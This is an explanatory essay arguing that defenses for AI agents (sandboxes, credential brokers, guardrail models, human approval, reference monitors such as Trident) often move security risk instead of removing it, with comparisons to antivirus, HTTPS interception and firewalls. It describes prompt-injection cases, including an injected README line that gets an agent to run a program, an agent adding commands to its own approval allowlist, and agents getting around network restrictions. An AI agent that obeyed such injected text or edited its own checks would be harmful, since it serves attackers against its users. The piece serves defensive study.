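# How defenses for AI agents move security risk instead of removing it

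## How AI agents are attacked and defended

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Because an agent acts on what it reads, someone who can put text in front of it may be able to control what it does. Developers respond by confining the agent, keeping secrets away from it, checking its actions with a second model, or asking a person to approve them. Each defense gives attackers a new target, such as the boundary around the agent, the place where the secrets are stored, the second model, or an approver who is tired. A defense can therefore move part of the risk to a new place, and may reduce the total by less than the developer expects.

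A developer might ask a coding agent running on their laptop to set up an open-source project and get its tests to pass. The agent reads the project's files and some documentation on the web, and runs commands in a shell. It also holds an API key, a string of characters that lets anyone who has it use a cloud service at the developer's expense. The agent runs under the developer's account, so it can open any file the developer can open and connect to any server on the internet.

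The *attack surface* of a system is every point where an attacker can put data into it, take data out or make it act. This agent's attack surface is every file and web page it reads, the output of every command it runs, every software package it installs, and the open internet connection through which data can leave.

### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as instructions. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a case much like the one above. An attacker adds a line to a project's introductory file telling AI assistants to download and run a program. The agent reads the file during setup and runs the program. The attacker never touches the laptop and need not know whose it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that one hostile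 email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarizes it.

Marc David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, recounts a similar case from October 2026, reported by the company Forever Security. It found a planted instruction file in the Downloads folder on a customer's machine. The file instructed a coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but could not work out how the file got there.

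SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has a known fix. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly built site passes them to the database, which executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database never executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that no such fix can be applied to language models. The developer's instructions, the user's request and outside text such as a web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can put tags around outside text, or train the model to give the user's instructions priority. Both measures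 make attacks harder, but neither provides the guarantee that parameterised queries do.

David C prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A component is a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks its legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. The coding agent has the developer's authority over the laptop, which the author of a web page lacks.

Even a model that could label every sentence correctly would still have to select which instructions to follow, because the developer wants the agent to follow some of those it finds. An agent that ignored the instructions in a setup guide, for example, could not do the job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from universities and companies including Google and NVIDIA, makes this point. It also conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past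 defenses that rely on the model to tell instructions from data.

Measured success rates vary widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger, so the researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind and make no claim about how often real attacks happen. In a separate benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), an automated judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. Newer or larger models did not reliably do better. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano.

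There is also evidence that the problem is shrinking. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* relays an Anthropic result in which no attack succeeded against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 across 129 test scenarios. But Anthropic also reports a coding test by the security company Gray Swan, whose automated attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and the older model that answers some requests in its place. With Anthropic's injection detectors switched on, the attacker still succeeded in 18.21% of attempts. Anthropic reasonably calls this a highly permissive test, since Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, with 200 tries at each. Even so, the results for Opus 5 vary so widely that developers should be slow to rely on any single number.

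### Four defenses for one agent

Suppose the developer starts with a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. It is meant to stop an injected command from reading private files elsewhere on the laptop or sending them to the attacker. The agent can open only the project folder, and its outgoing traffic must pass through an *egress proxy*, a server that allows connections only to permitted sites, such as the one that hosts software packages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that an injection with limited impact in a tight sandbox could leak data or change systems if the agent had broad access to files and stored credentials.

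The developer has now added two components, the software that enforces the boundary and the proxy. The proxy acts as a *reference monitor*, the component that allows or refuses each action according to a policy. Both belong to the *trusted computing base* (TCB), the components that must work correctly for the system's security rules to hold. Researchers define the TCB differently. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the model out, because the rules should hold even when the model does what the attacker wants. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the model's weights and its system prompt. Both sources include sandboxes, because a rule can fail if the component that enforces it fails.

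The API key is still in the sandbox with the agent, which needs it to work. To protect the key from theft, the developer uses *token substitution*, which replaces a secret or personal detail with a placeholder before the agent sees it. (Vendors often call this tokenization, but it is unrelated to the tokens a language model reads.) When the agent sends a request to the cloud service, a *credential broker*, which keeps the real secrets, replaces the placeholder with the key as the request goes out. An injection may still get the agent to reveal everything it has, but the attacker receives a placeholder that is useless anywhere else.

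This defense adds a broker, which now holds the key and may also hold the keys of many other agents. An attacker who can steer the agent can still misuse the key by having the agent send harmful requests through the broker. The broker then becomes a confused deputy too, because it attaches the real key to any request its rules permit.

The sandbox and the broker both control access, but some harmful actions need no extra access. In one type of attack that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the user asks a coding agent to fix a bug and the injection directs it to insert a backdoor. The agent needs to edit code to do its job, so neither control blocks the backdoor. A *guardrail model*, which checks an agent's inputs or proposed actions and allows or blocks them, might catch this. Anthropic uses two checks in its coding product, Claude Code. Detectors called probes inspect what the tools return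 before the model acts on it, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic reasons that an attack would have to defeat both independently.

The guardrail model is also vulnerable, because it has to judge text that the attacker may have written. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls such guards "unpredictably probabilistic reference monitors": no formal specification exists of which actions they should allow, so nobody can prove that they will enforce the intended policy. The paper also cites work in which attackers got past both the model and its guard by combining an attack designed for each. The developer must also decide whether a guardrail that cannot complete a check, perhaps because the service is down, should *fail open* and let the action through, or *fail closed* and stop both the action and the agent's work.

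Finally, the developer can require human approval for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo, such as publishing a package, to stop harmful actions that have passed the automatic checks. This adds a person to the system, along with an easily overlooked rule that determines which actions need that person's approval. In a vulnerability that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but mistakenly exempted one. Text hidden in a code file could lead the agent to read the developer's API keys and send them out with that command, without giving the developer a chance to refuse.

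People also approve things they should not. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through approval prompts without reading them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". Checking the agent's report afterwards is a weak substitute. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, competitors achieved 8,648 successful attacks, and in most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final message gave no sign of it.

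### Removed, reduced and relocated risk

Suppose the coding agent's API key also carries permission to delete stored data, which none of the developer's tasks needs. If the developer revokes that permission, an attacker can still inject an instruction to delete the data, but the cloud service will reject the request. This removes a risk instead of moving it, because no new component gains the power to delete and the cloud service checks permissions as it did before. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states the general principle that narrowing the set of permitted actions keeps every previously forbidden action forbidden, as long as the rules keep their meaning and their enforcement stays correct and unchanged.

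Removing a risk usually means giving up something useful. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to deny every agent at least one of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and communication with the outside. An attacker needs the agent to have all three to steal data through an injection, but a coding agent also needs all three to read documentation, use private code and call a cloud service. Removing an unused permission is easier because the agent can still do its work.

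A defense *reduces* a risk *in place* when the same attack on the same component succeeds less often. Better model training can do this. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark built from attacks in Gray Swan's competitions, an attacker with 15 tries had a 6.5% chance of success against Claude Fable 5 and a 1.0% chance against Fable 5.1. If the developer upgrades the coding agent to a better-trained model, hostile text still reaches the model through the same documents but succeeds less often.

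Before the developer installed the broker, a thief could get the API key by fooling the agent. Now the thief has to break into the broker or trick it into giving up the key. The risk of theft through the broker is a *relocated risk*, meaning the part of the original risk that arises at a new or different component once a defense is in place. *Residual risk* is all the risk that remains with the defense in place, including relocated risk. For the coding agent, it also includes misuse of the key through the broker.

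Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 contain a less obvious case. A classifier meant to prevent misuse of the model for hacking hands some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the harder of two coding tests, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful injection came through it. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. These results don't establish whether the classifier made the agent less safe, because it did not divert requests at random, and the requests that look like hacking may also carry the most potent injections. They do show that the injections succeeded only through the older model, which was handling those requests because of a safeguard against a different risk.

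### Safer than before, and against whom

Attackers can target all four defenses, but that alone doesn't show that any of them has failed. A broker that attackers breach once in ten years may still be much safer than an agent that leaks its key every month. Evaluating a defense means asking whether it makes the system safer, and against which attackers.

How well a defense works can depend on who is attacking. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish five kinds of attacker: an outsider with no special access, someone who controls content the agent reads, someone who tampers with software the agent depends on, an insider, and someone who has taken over a service the agent relies on. The broker protects the coding agent's key well against the author of a hostile web page. But it may not protect the key at all against an insider who administers the broker, and if the broker stores the keys of a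 hundred agents, that insider can now take them all at once. Comparing these risks requires estimating how likely each attacker is and how much each could take.

The risk depends on how many times an attacker can try, as well as on access. In the harder coding test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's probes cut the success rate of a single attempt by more than three quarters, from 56.87% to 12.80%. But Gray Swan's attacker had 200 tries at each of the 40 scenarios, and it succeeded at least once in 38 of them without the probes and in 36 with them. The probes therefore made almost no difference against an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely can, since repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. For the developer of the coding agent, this holds only if someone checks the failed attempts.

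## Why a security component must itself be trusted

Each defense on the developer's laptop depends on some component working correctly, such as the sandbox software, the proxy, the broker or the guardrail model. About fifty years ago, researchers worked out the requirements for such a component on shared mainframes, and many current proposals for securing agents start from those requirements.

James P. Anderson wrote the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some users might write hostile programs, so the computer had to check every time a program tried to access data. Anderson called this idea a reference monitor. He required the mechanism that implements it to be invoked on every access, tamper-proof, and small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

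The coding agent's egress proxy fails the first requirement if traffic can leave the sandbox by another route. It fails the second if the agent can edit the file that lists the permitted sites. A proxy that meets both can still fail the third if it is so large that reviewers may miss a vulnerability.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to keep a protection system as simple and small as they can, a principle they called *economy of mechanism*. An error that opens an improper route to data goes unnoticed in normal use, because ordinary users don't try improper routes. Reviewers have to look for it by methods such as reading the code line by line, which works only on a small, simple design. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimize any mechanism that many users share and all depend on. A credential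 broker that serves a hundred agents is such a mechanism.

A defense's own code joins the trusted computing base (TCB), which adds a risk that testing whether the defense blocks attacks won't reveal. The defense is worthwhile when it lets the developer stop trusting something larger or less reliable than what it adds. Attack-surface formulas are attempts to quantify this tradeoff.

### The confused deputy

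A component can also work as its programmers intended and still serve an attacker. Norm Hardy's article *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The same directory held a file called BILL, which contained billing information.

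A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered SYSX, where the billing file was stored, and opened it. The compiler then wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

In Hardy's account, the operating system enforced its rules correctly, and the compiler wrote where the customer told it to. The problem was that the compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. A list of forbidden names inside the compiler would have protected only the files that its programmers thought of. Hardy's solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and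 carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a name. Customers had no capability for the billing file, so they could not have given the compiler one.

The credential broker has much the same limitation as the compiler. Proving that it applies its rules correctly won't stop an injected request from misusing the API key if those rules permit the request.

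### Treating the model as hostile

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this older work to agents. It argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, assuming nothing about its behavior and enforcing the rules outside it. The reference monitor should then refuse a forbidden request whether it results from an injection, an ordinary mistake or a misaligned goal.

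The paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the TCB. An operating system has to withstand any request from a hostile program. The paper applies the same standard to every part of the TCB that the agent can reach. A proxy built for well-behaved software does not meet that standard.

Five principles organize the paper's advice:

- *Least privilege*: give each component only the permissions that its task requires.
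- *TCB tamper resistance*: protect the trusted components from modification.
- *Complete mediation*: have the monitor check every request, with no way around it.
- *Secure information flow*: control where data goes after a component has legitimately read it.
- *Human weak link*: design for the fact that users misread permission prompts, administrators write loose policies and programmers put bugs in monitors.

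Tamper resistance and complete mediation are Anderson's first two requirements under other names. Smallness is not among the five, though the paper recommends a minimal trusted computing base (TCB).

The paper then applies the principles to eleven attacks that security researchers demonstrated on real products. Its summary marks all eleven as violations of secure information flow, and the other violations vary by attack.

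| Target | What an attacker could get | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Emails and other private data | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (port-sharing tool) | The agent's entire file system | Least privilege |
| Devin (shell and browser) | Stored secrets | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT's memory feature | All of the user's later conversations | TCB tamper resistance |
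| Amp | Control of commands on the developer's machine | TCB tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | The user's account | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools that use language models | Clipboard access and leaked data | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Personal details from a site where the user was logged in | Human weak link |
| Cursor | Repository secrets and cloud credentials | Least privilege |
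| Claude Code | API keys | Least privilege |
| Agents that operate a computer's screen | Control of commands on the agent's machine | Least privilege, human weak link |

Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, kept a list of commands that could run without approval, and the agent could edit the file that contained it. An injection could therefore have the agent add commands to the list. Amp's approval check could then apply its rules correctly and still let the attacker's commands through.

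These cases are better evidence of how attacks work than of how common each weakness is. Johann Rehberger, one of the paper's authors, published ten of the eleven. The classification also involves judgment. For the Cursor attack, the paper's text also lists complete mediation and tamper resistance, which its summary omits.

### One request through Trident

*Trident* (2026) describes a system built on similar principles and lists what its designers still have to trust once they stop trusting the model. Trident divides the agent among three language models. A planner chooses actions but never reads raw text from untrusted sources. A data model reads that text but has no permissions. A policy model writes the rules for each task from trusted material alone. A reference monitor, which is ordinary software rather than an AI model, checks every output of all three models.

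In the paper's main example, a manager named Jane forwards a caterer's email about a team event. The user asks the agent to carry out the requests in the email, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. An attacker has added two lines to the email, one with new bank details for the payment and one with a request to send the attendee list, including dietary and access needs, to an outside address. An agent that fixed its whole plan before reading the email would resist both lines, but it couldn't do the job, because the details of the task are only in the email.

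| Step | What happens | What must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before any task | An administrator writes a root policy that no task may exceed. It allows payments of up to $5,000 to three vendors on file. | The limits, the vendor list and the choice of which data sources to trust |
| Starting the task | The policy model writes narrower rules from the user's request: one payment, and mail to Jane and one vendor contact. The monitor checks that these rules stay within the root policy. | The checking software. Rules that are looser than the task needs will still pass if the root policy allows them. |
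| Opening the email | The monitor stores the text and gives the planner only a reference to it. | The separation between the models, and the labels that mark data as untrusted |
| Asking about the email | The data model reports that the email contains an invoice and which of the three vendors sent it. The amount stays hidden from the planner. | The monitor's limits on the form of an answer. The answer itself may be false. |
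| Finding the account | The agent looks up the vendor in the company's records. The monitor then permits one payment to the account listed there. | The vendor record and the tool that reads it |
| Paying | The monitor checks the payment against every rule and carries it out. | That no payment can go around the monitor, and that nothing changes between check and payment |
| Going beyond the task's rules | If an action exceeds the task's rules but not the root policy, the monitor may ask the user. | The approval screen and the user's judgment |

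The monitor blocks both injected lines using rules that existed before any model read the email. The payment rule accepts only an account number from a vendor record, and the attacker's number came from the email. The outside address is rejected because it belongs to neither Jane nor the vendor contact. This is close to Hardy's remedy, since the email can influence which vendor gets paid but can't supply the account. The email can still supply a false amount, which the monitor will accept up to the $5,000 cap.

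*Trident* lists the monitor, the approval gateway and the root policy as its trusted computing base (TCB), which excludes all three models. But its proofs also assume that tools work as specified and report facts such as an email's sender correctly. The mail server and the vendor database are therefore part of the TCB too, though the paper doesn't list them.

The proofs also establish a limit on how far untrusted text can steer the planner. The monitor counts each answer from the data model against a budget measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among three vendors uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58. A second budget covers what the planner learns from whether its requests succeed or fail. If the two budgets are β and σ, then with everything else fixed, an attacker can bring about at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions. If both budgets are zero, the attacker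 can't change the sequence.

That bound grows quickly. A typical run on the researchers' new benchmark used roughly 24 bits, and budgets totaling 24 bits would allow about 17 million sequences. Even one bit can cause harm if it selects between two actions and the policy permits a harmful one. In the main experiments, the researchers set the budgets too high to stop anything, and they credit the results to the hidden text, the policy and the user's review.

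Trident performed well on a benchmark of 45 tasks that require reading untrusted content. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded in 12.9% to 68.1% of runs, depending on the model. Against Trident, 3.4% to 4.8% succeeded when every request for approval was granted automatically, and none did when a simulated user refused every request that showed the attacker's action. Under attack, Trident completed 54% to 74% of the tasks. The researchers also proved their guarantees for a formal model of the monitor, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They verified selected routines of the working program and left the rest for later, so the program only partly meets Anderson's third requirement.

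The same experiments show why the policy model, which writes the rules, must not read untrusted text. Progent, an earlier defense, moves part of the risk to its policy model by having it revise the rules as tools return results. An injection in those results can cause the model to loosen the rules. When every revision was approved, attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs.

### When the policy is wrong

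Even with the careful simulated user, one attack on Trident succeeded, out of 909 run with one of the four models on an older benchmark, AgentDojo. The injection was an instruction to visit a web page, which the researchers' own root policy allowed without approval for any task of that type. The monitor correctly enforced the policy and permitted the visit.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that keeps a graph of which earlier messages and files may have influenced each action and checks the action against written rules. One rule blocks an email to an outside recipient if the email depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. The paper states that its guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. The guarantee also requires the monitor to intercept every relevant action and the graph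 to be accurate. If the graph lacks the link between a secret file and an email, for example, the rule won't apply.

People who write rules for a monitor can easily leave something out. In one experiment, the rule named only the email tool, which was the agent's only way to send data out. If someone later gave that agent a browser, the rule would let it post the same data on a website, even though no part of the monitor had broken.

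A general-purpose agent can rarely use a fixed security policy. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an agent that a user asks to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage projects. On that site, the agent needs only to open the issue's page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change, but by then the agent has untrusted text in its context. Some rules are also hard to state exactly. A program can't enforce "Do not share sensitive data" until someone defines which data are sensitive.

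Palumbo and colleagues offer a tool that uses a language model to translate such instructions into formal rules. They warn that the translation is not guaranteed to be correct and may drop a condition, so people need to validate the rules before using them.

Strict rules also make an agent less useful. On AgentDojo, adding FORGE's rules to a prompt-based defense cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 83.7% to 62.5%. Losing about one task in five gives the agent's owner a strong reason to loosen the rules.

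How much a careful policy adds depends on the other defenses around it. In a single test with one model, *Trident* replaced its hand-written root policies with generic ones that allowed all reading and required a task rule or an approval for all writing. When every approval request was granted, the attack success rate rose slightly, from 4.1% to 5.8%. The hand-written policies helped mainly by refusing some actions that would otherwise have gone to the user for approval.

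### Small monitors and large ones

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that moving trust out of the model is real progress. In Trinity, the architecture they propose, the model can only suggest actions from a fixed list of types. A parser and a policy engine, neither of which uses a language model, decide whether to allow each suggestion, and a trusted adapter turns the allowed ones into tool calls. The parser, policy engine and adapter form the trusted computing base (TCB), along with a log and software that tracks sensitive data. An attacker who completely controls the model that reads untrusted text still controls only its suggestions.

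The risk has moved to the parser, the engine and the adapters. A good reason to prefer it there is that programmers know how to test a parser and can sometimes prove it correct, which nobody can yet do for a language model.

Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that Trinity blocks only actions that the policy forbids, so an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful email. Their theorem assumes that the policy engine is correct and that every action passes through it. They also concede that designing the rules is hard. They give performance targets, such as no forbidden actions and a typical delay under 50 milliseconds, but no measurements.

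*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) starts from the same principle but proposes a much larger system, an operating system for agents that controls their identity, incoming text, memory and use of tools. Its trusted computing base (TCB) includes a central registry that issues identities, the kernel itself, three adapters, part of the host operating system and cryptographic software. Anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge the identity of any agent, which the paper calls catastrophic. Agents that declare their own names are easy to impersonate, but there is no single key that would let a thief impersonate all of them.

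AgentKernel's TCB also contains language models. The paper's security analysis does not list them as trusted components, but its discussion of limitations adds two: a filter for incoming text and a validator for ambiguous actions. The operating system strictly enforces a list of the files and connections each tool may use, but the validator can help determine what goes on that list. An attacker who fools the validator could make that list too permissive, though still within the agent's fixed outer limits. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the TCB is large and that they have not minimized it, and they ask whether fixed checks could replace the validator.

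Christodorescu and colleagues explain why even a fairly accurate model is a weak foundation. In their example, a monitor correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, and attackers exploit the other 1%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and attackers who learn from their failures should do better. The 99% is an illustration, and guardrail models have often done worse in tests. The researchers suspect that nobody can build a provable defense on such a component. The same fourteen people wrote *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, and five of them worked on FORGE, so the agreement among these papers is not independent confirmation.

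The case for small monitors is strongest when fixed rules can describe what the owner wants to forbid, every such action must go through the monitor, and the monitor is simple enough to verify. A rule that allows payments only to vendors on file is a good example. Much of the remaining risk then lies in the rules and the company's records, which people can read and correct.

The pessimistic view is more convincing for tasks that need judgment. No fixed rule can determine whether a code change contains a backdoor, or whether a sentence in an email is a request that the user would endorse, so designers give the decision to a model or a person. In 18 of the tasks on the *Trident* benchmark, the untrusted content determines which actions to take. Trident completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs on those tasks. When every approval was granted, 148 of the 175 successful attacks across the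 benchmark came from those 18 tasks.

Pessimism is also warranted when the boundary includes software too large to verify. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions through a shared service for software packages. The paper attributes this to a poor implementation rather than a flaw in the principle, which seems right. But it also accepts that containment is especially hard to build and validate when it depends on large, general-purpose services, which coding agents commonly need.

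Designers who need a model's judgment can limit how much they trust it. They can require a fixed rule to allow each action first and let the model only add refusals, so that an attacker who fools the model still can't get an action through that the rule forbids. If the model's approval is enough by itself, the model is part of the trusted computing base (TCB), and any harmful action it wrongly approves gets past the defense.

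## What antivirus software, network appliances and chip cards showed

Companies used security components that handle hostile input long before they used AI agents, so there is a longer record of how those components fared. That evidence is observational, and most published figures count flaws or losses but not the attacks that a defense stopped.

### Scanners that open hostile files

Antivirus software has to open a suspicious file to find out whether it is malicious, so its scan engine needs many parsers (programs that interpret file formats) for everything from slide shows to compressed programs. Vendors have often run this engine with full control of the computer.

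*How to Compromise Enterprise Endpoint* (Ormandy, 2016) reported several critical flaws in the engine that the antivirus vendor Symantec used across its products. Tavis Ormandy worked for Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws. One flaw was in code that unpacks compressed programs for inspection. On Windows, Symantec ran that code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an attacker who exploits a memory error can take over the whole machine.

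An email attachment normally does nothing until someone opens it, but Symantec's flawed engine scanned files automatically, so a malicious attachment could compromise a computer without being opened. Ormandy warned that such an attack could spread without any action by users and reach every computer in a company. Symantec's home, business and email-server products used the same engine and had the same flaws. The engine also contained open-source code that Symantec had not updated for at least seven years, and dozens of publicly known flaws in that code affected the company's products.

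These findings describe what attackers could have done. Ormandy reports no real attacks through the flaws and doesn't estimate how many infections Symantec's products prevented. A customer would need to know how often each happened to decide whether the software made them safer. The number of known flaws in a product also depends on how hard people look for them. Project Zero had found similar problems in products from Kaspersky, ESET and other vendors, but it had chosen to examine those products.

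The findings are better evidence about design. A scanner has to read hostile files, but its parsers don't have to run in the kernel, and Ormandy recommends sandboxing them. Software that isn't a defense can carry the same danger. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on a Samsung phone service that scans users' pictures to provide AI features. Samsung ran the image parser without a sandbox, so a single flaw in it gave attackers every photo and video on the phone. Like Symantec's engine, the service parsed hostile files while holding far more access than parsing requires.

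A component with that much access can also do great damage without an attacker. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon sensor, which watches Windows computers for intrusions and runs partly in the kernel. The sensor failed while reading the update, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but by then many computers could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them by hand.

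In effect, the sensor failed closed and stopped its customers' work entirely. The error reached millions of machines because so many organizations relied on the same sensor and received the same update at almost the same time. They may still have been better off with the sensor than without it, since nobody knows how many intrusions it had prevented.

### Products that decrypt web traffic

Most websites use HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic between the browser and the site. Before connecting, the browser checks the site's certificate, a signed statement of its identity, and warns the user unless an issuer the browser trusts has signed it. But encryption prevents a company's security tools from checking the traffic for incoming malware or outgoing stolen data.

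Interception products get around this by placing themselves between the browser and the site. The product, or the administrator who deploys it, first adds a new certificate issuer to the list each computer trusts. When someone visits a site, the product presents the browser with a certificate it has just made for that site. It decrypts and inspects the traffic, then sends it to the real site over a second encrypted connection.

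The browser can now verify only its connection to the product. The product, instead of the browser, has to check the real site's certificate and choose strong encryption for its own connection to that site. An egress proxy that searches an agent's encrypted traffic for secrets takes over the same jobs.

*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured how antivirus software and network appliances affect the security of the connections they intercept. A browser starts each connection by listing the encryption methods it supports, and each browser's list is different. If a connection is labeled as coming from Chrome but lists methods that Chrome has never supported, another program must have made it. The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion connections in 2015 and 2016, at Firefox's update servers, a group of shopping sites, and Cloudflare,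 which delivers web pages for many sites. They then compared the security of each intercepted connection with what the user's own browser would have offered.

| Where they measured | Share of connections intercepted | Of those, less secure | Of those, severely broken | Of those, more secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
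| Cloudflare (US networks) | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

Network appliances did worst. Among shopping-site connections that showed signs of passing through one, 62.3% became less secure and 58.1% were severely broken, meaning that an attacker on the network could intercept and decrypt them.

The researchers also tested products directly. With default settings, eleven of twelve corporate appliances weakened connections, and five introduced severe vulnerabilities. Of twenty products that run on the user's computer, including antivirus software, eighteen weakened connections and ten introduced severe vulnerabilities. Some products didn't check a site's certificate at all, so they would have accepted an impostor's site.

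Security products may not explain all of the Firefox figures. Nearly half of the intercepted connections came from Android phones, and the researchers couldn't tell which apps were responsible. One configuration on Android 4 made up 21.6% of the intercepted connections and more than half of the severely broken ones. The Cloudflare figures are uncertain because automated programs often pretend to be browsers, which looks like interception. The researchers initially got a rate of 31%, then reached 10.9% by filtering out likely abuse and keeping only large US networks that mainly serve ordinary users.

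Interception did help some people with old browsers, because the product's encryption was better than the browsers'. But part of the 14.0% gain at Cloudflare comes from when the measurements were taken. Between the first and last measurements, browser makers abandoned an old cipher called RC4, and the researchers lowered their grades for browsers that still offered it.

The study found that most of the products secured connections less well than the browser did. It measured only the strength of connections, not the malware or data leaks that the products caught or the attacks on the weakened connections, so it can't establish whether the products' users were safer overall.

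One appliance and two antivirus products passed on the browser's own list of encryption methods and earned the top grade, but even they lacked some newer checks that browsers make, such as consulting a built-in list of revoked certificates. Better engineering also leaves the added certificate issuer in place. *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection* (Schneier, 2019) quotes a US National Security Agency advisory that names abuse of this issuer as the primary risk. An attacker who controls the issuer can create certificates that every computer in the organization will accept. The advisory says organizations can mitigate these risks and doesn't tell them to stop inspecting traffic.

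A simpler remedy for antivirus software is to stop intercepting connections. The software runs on the same computer as the browser and can already read the files and the browser's memory, so Durumeric and colleagues urge vendors to reconsider whether they need interception. Stopping it would remove the added risk, and users would lose little protection if the software can find the same malware another way.

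### Firewalls and VPN appliances

A firewall blocks unwanted traffic at the edge of a network, and a VPN appliance lets authorized people in from outside. Each is a computer that outsiders can reach and that has privileged access to the network behind it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group counts the zero-days exploited each year, which it defines as vulnerabilities that someone exploited before a patch was publicly available. It draws on its own investigations and on reports it considers reliable. In the count for 2025, Charrier and colleagues list 90 zero-days, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Of the 90, 43 were in products made for organizations, including 21 (23% of the 90) in security and networking products. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to state espionage groups targeted security appliances and other devices at the edge of networks.

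This doesn't mean that firewalls cause a quarter of the problem, because the 21 include flaws in ordinary networking equipment as well as in security products. Attackers also target these devices because they face the internet, as some machine must. If a company removed its firewall, attackers would turn to the servers behind it. A fair comparison would need the number of successful attacks on similar networks with and without the appliance, which the count doesn't include.

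Imperfect detection also introduces errors. Most edge devices can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, so a break-in may go unnoticed. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices and think the true number is probably higher. Each zero-day counts once, however many networks attackers used it against, so the list doesn't measure harm.

The kinds of flaws are more informative than their number. In security and networking products, Charrier and colleagues often found missing checks on input and incomplete checks on who may do what. They regard these as basic failures that proper engineering can fix. In late 2025 they also obtained an exploit that could give an attacker complete control of a type of SonicWall appliance that manages remote access to networks. The exploit combined several flaws, one of which SonicWall hadn't yet patched.

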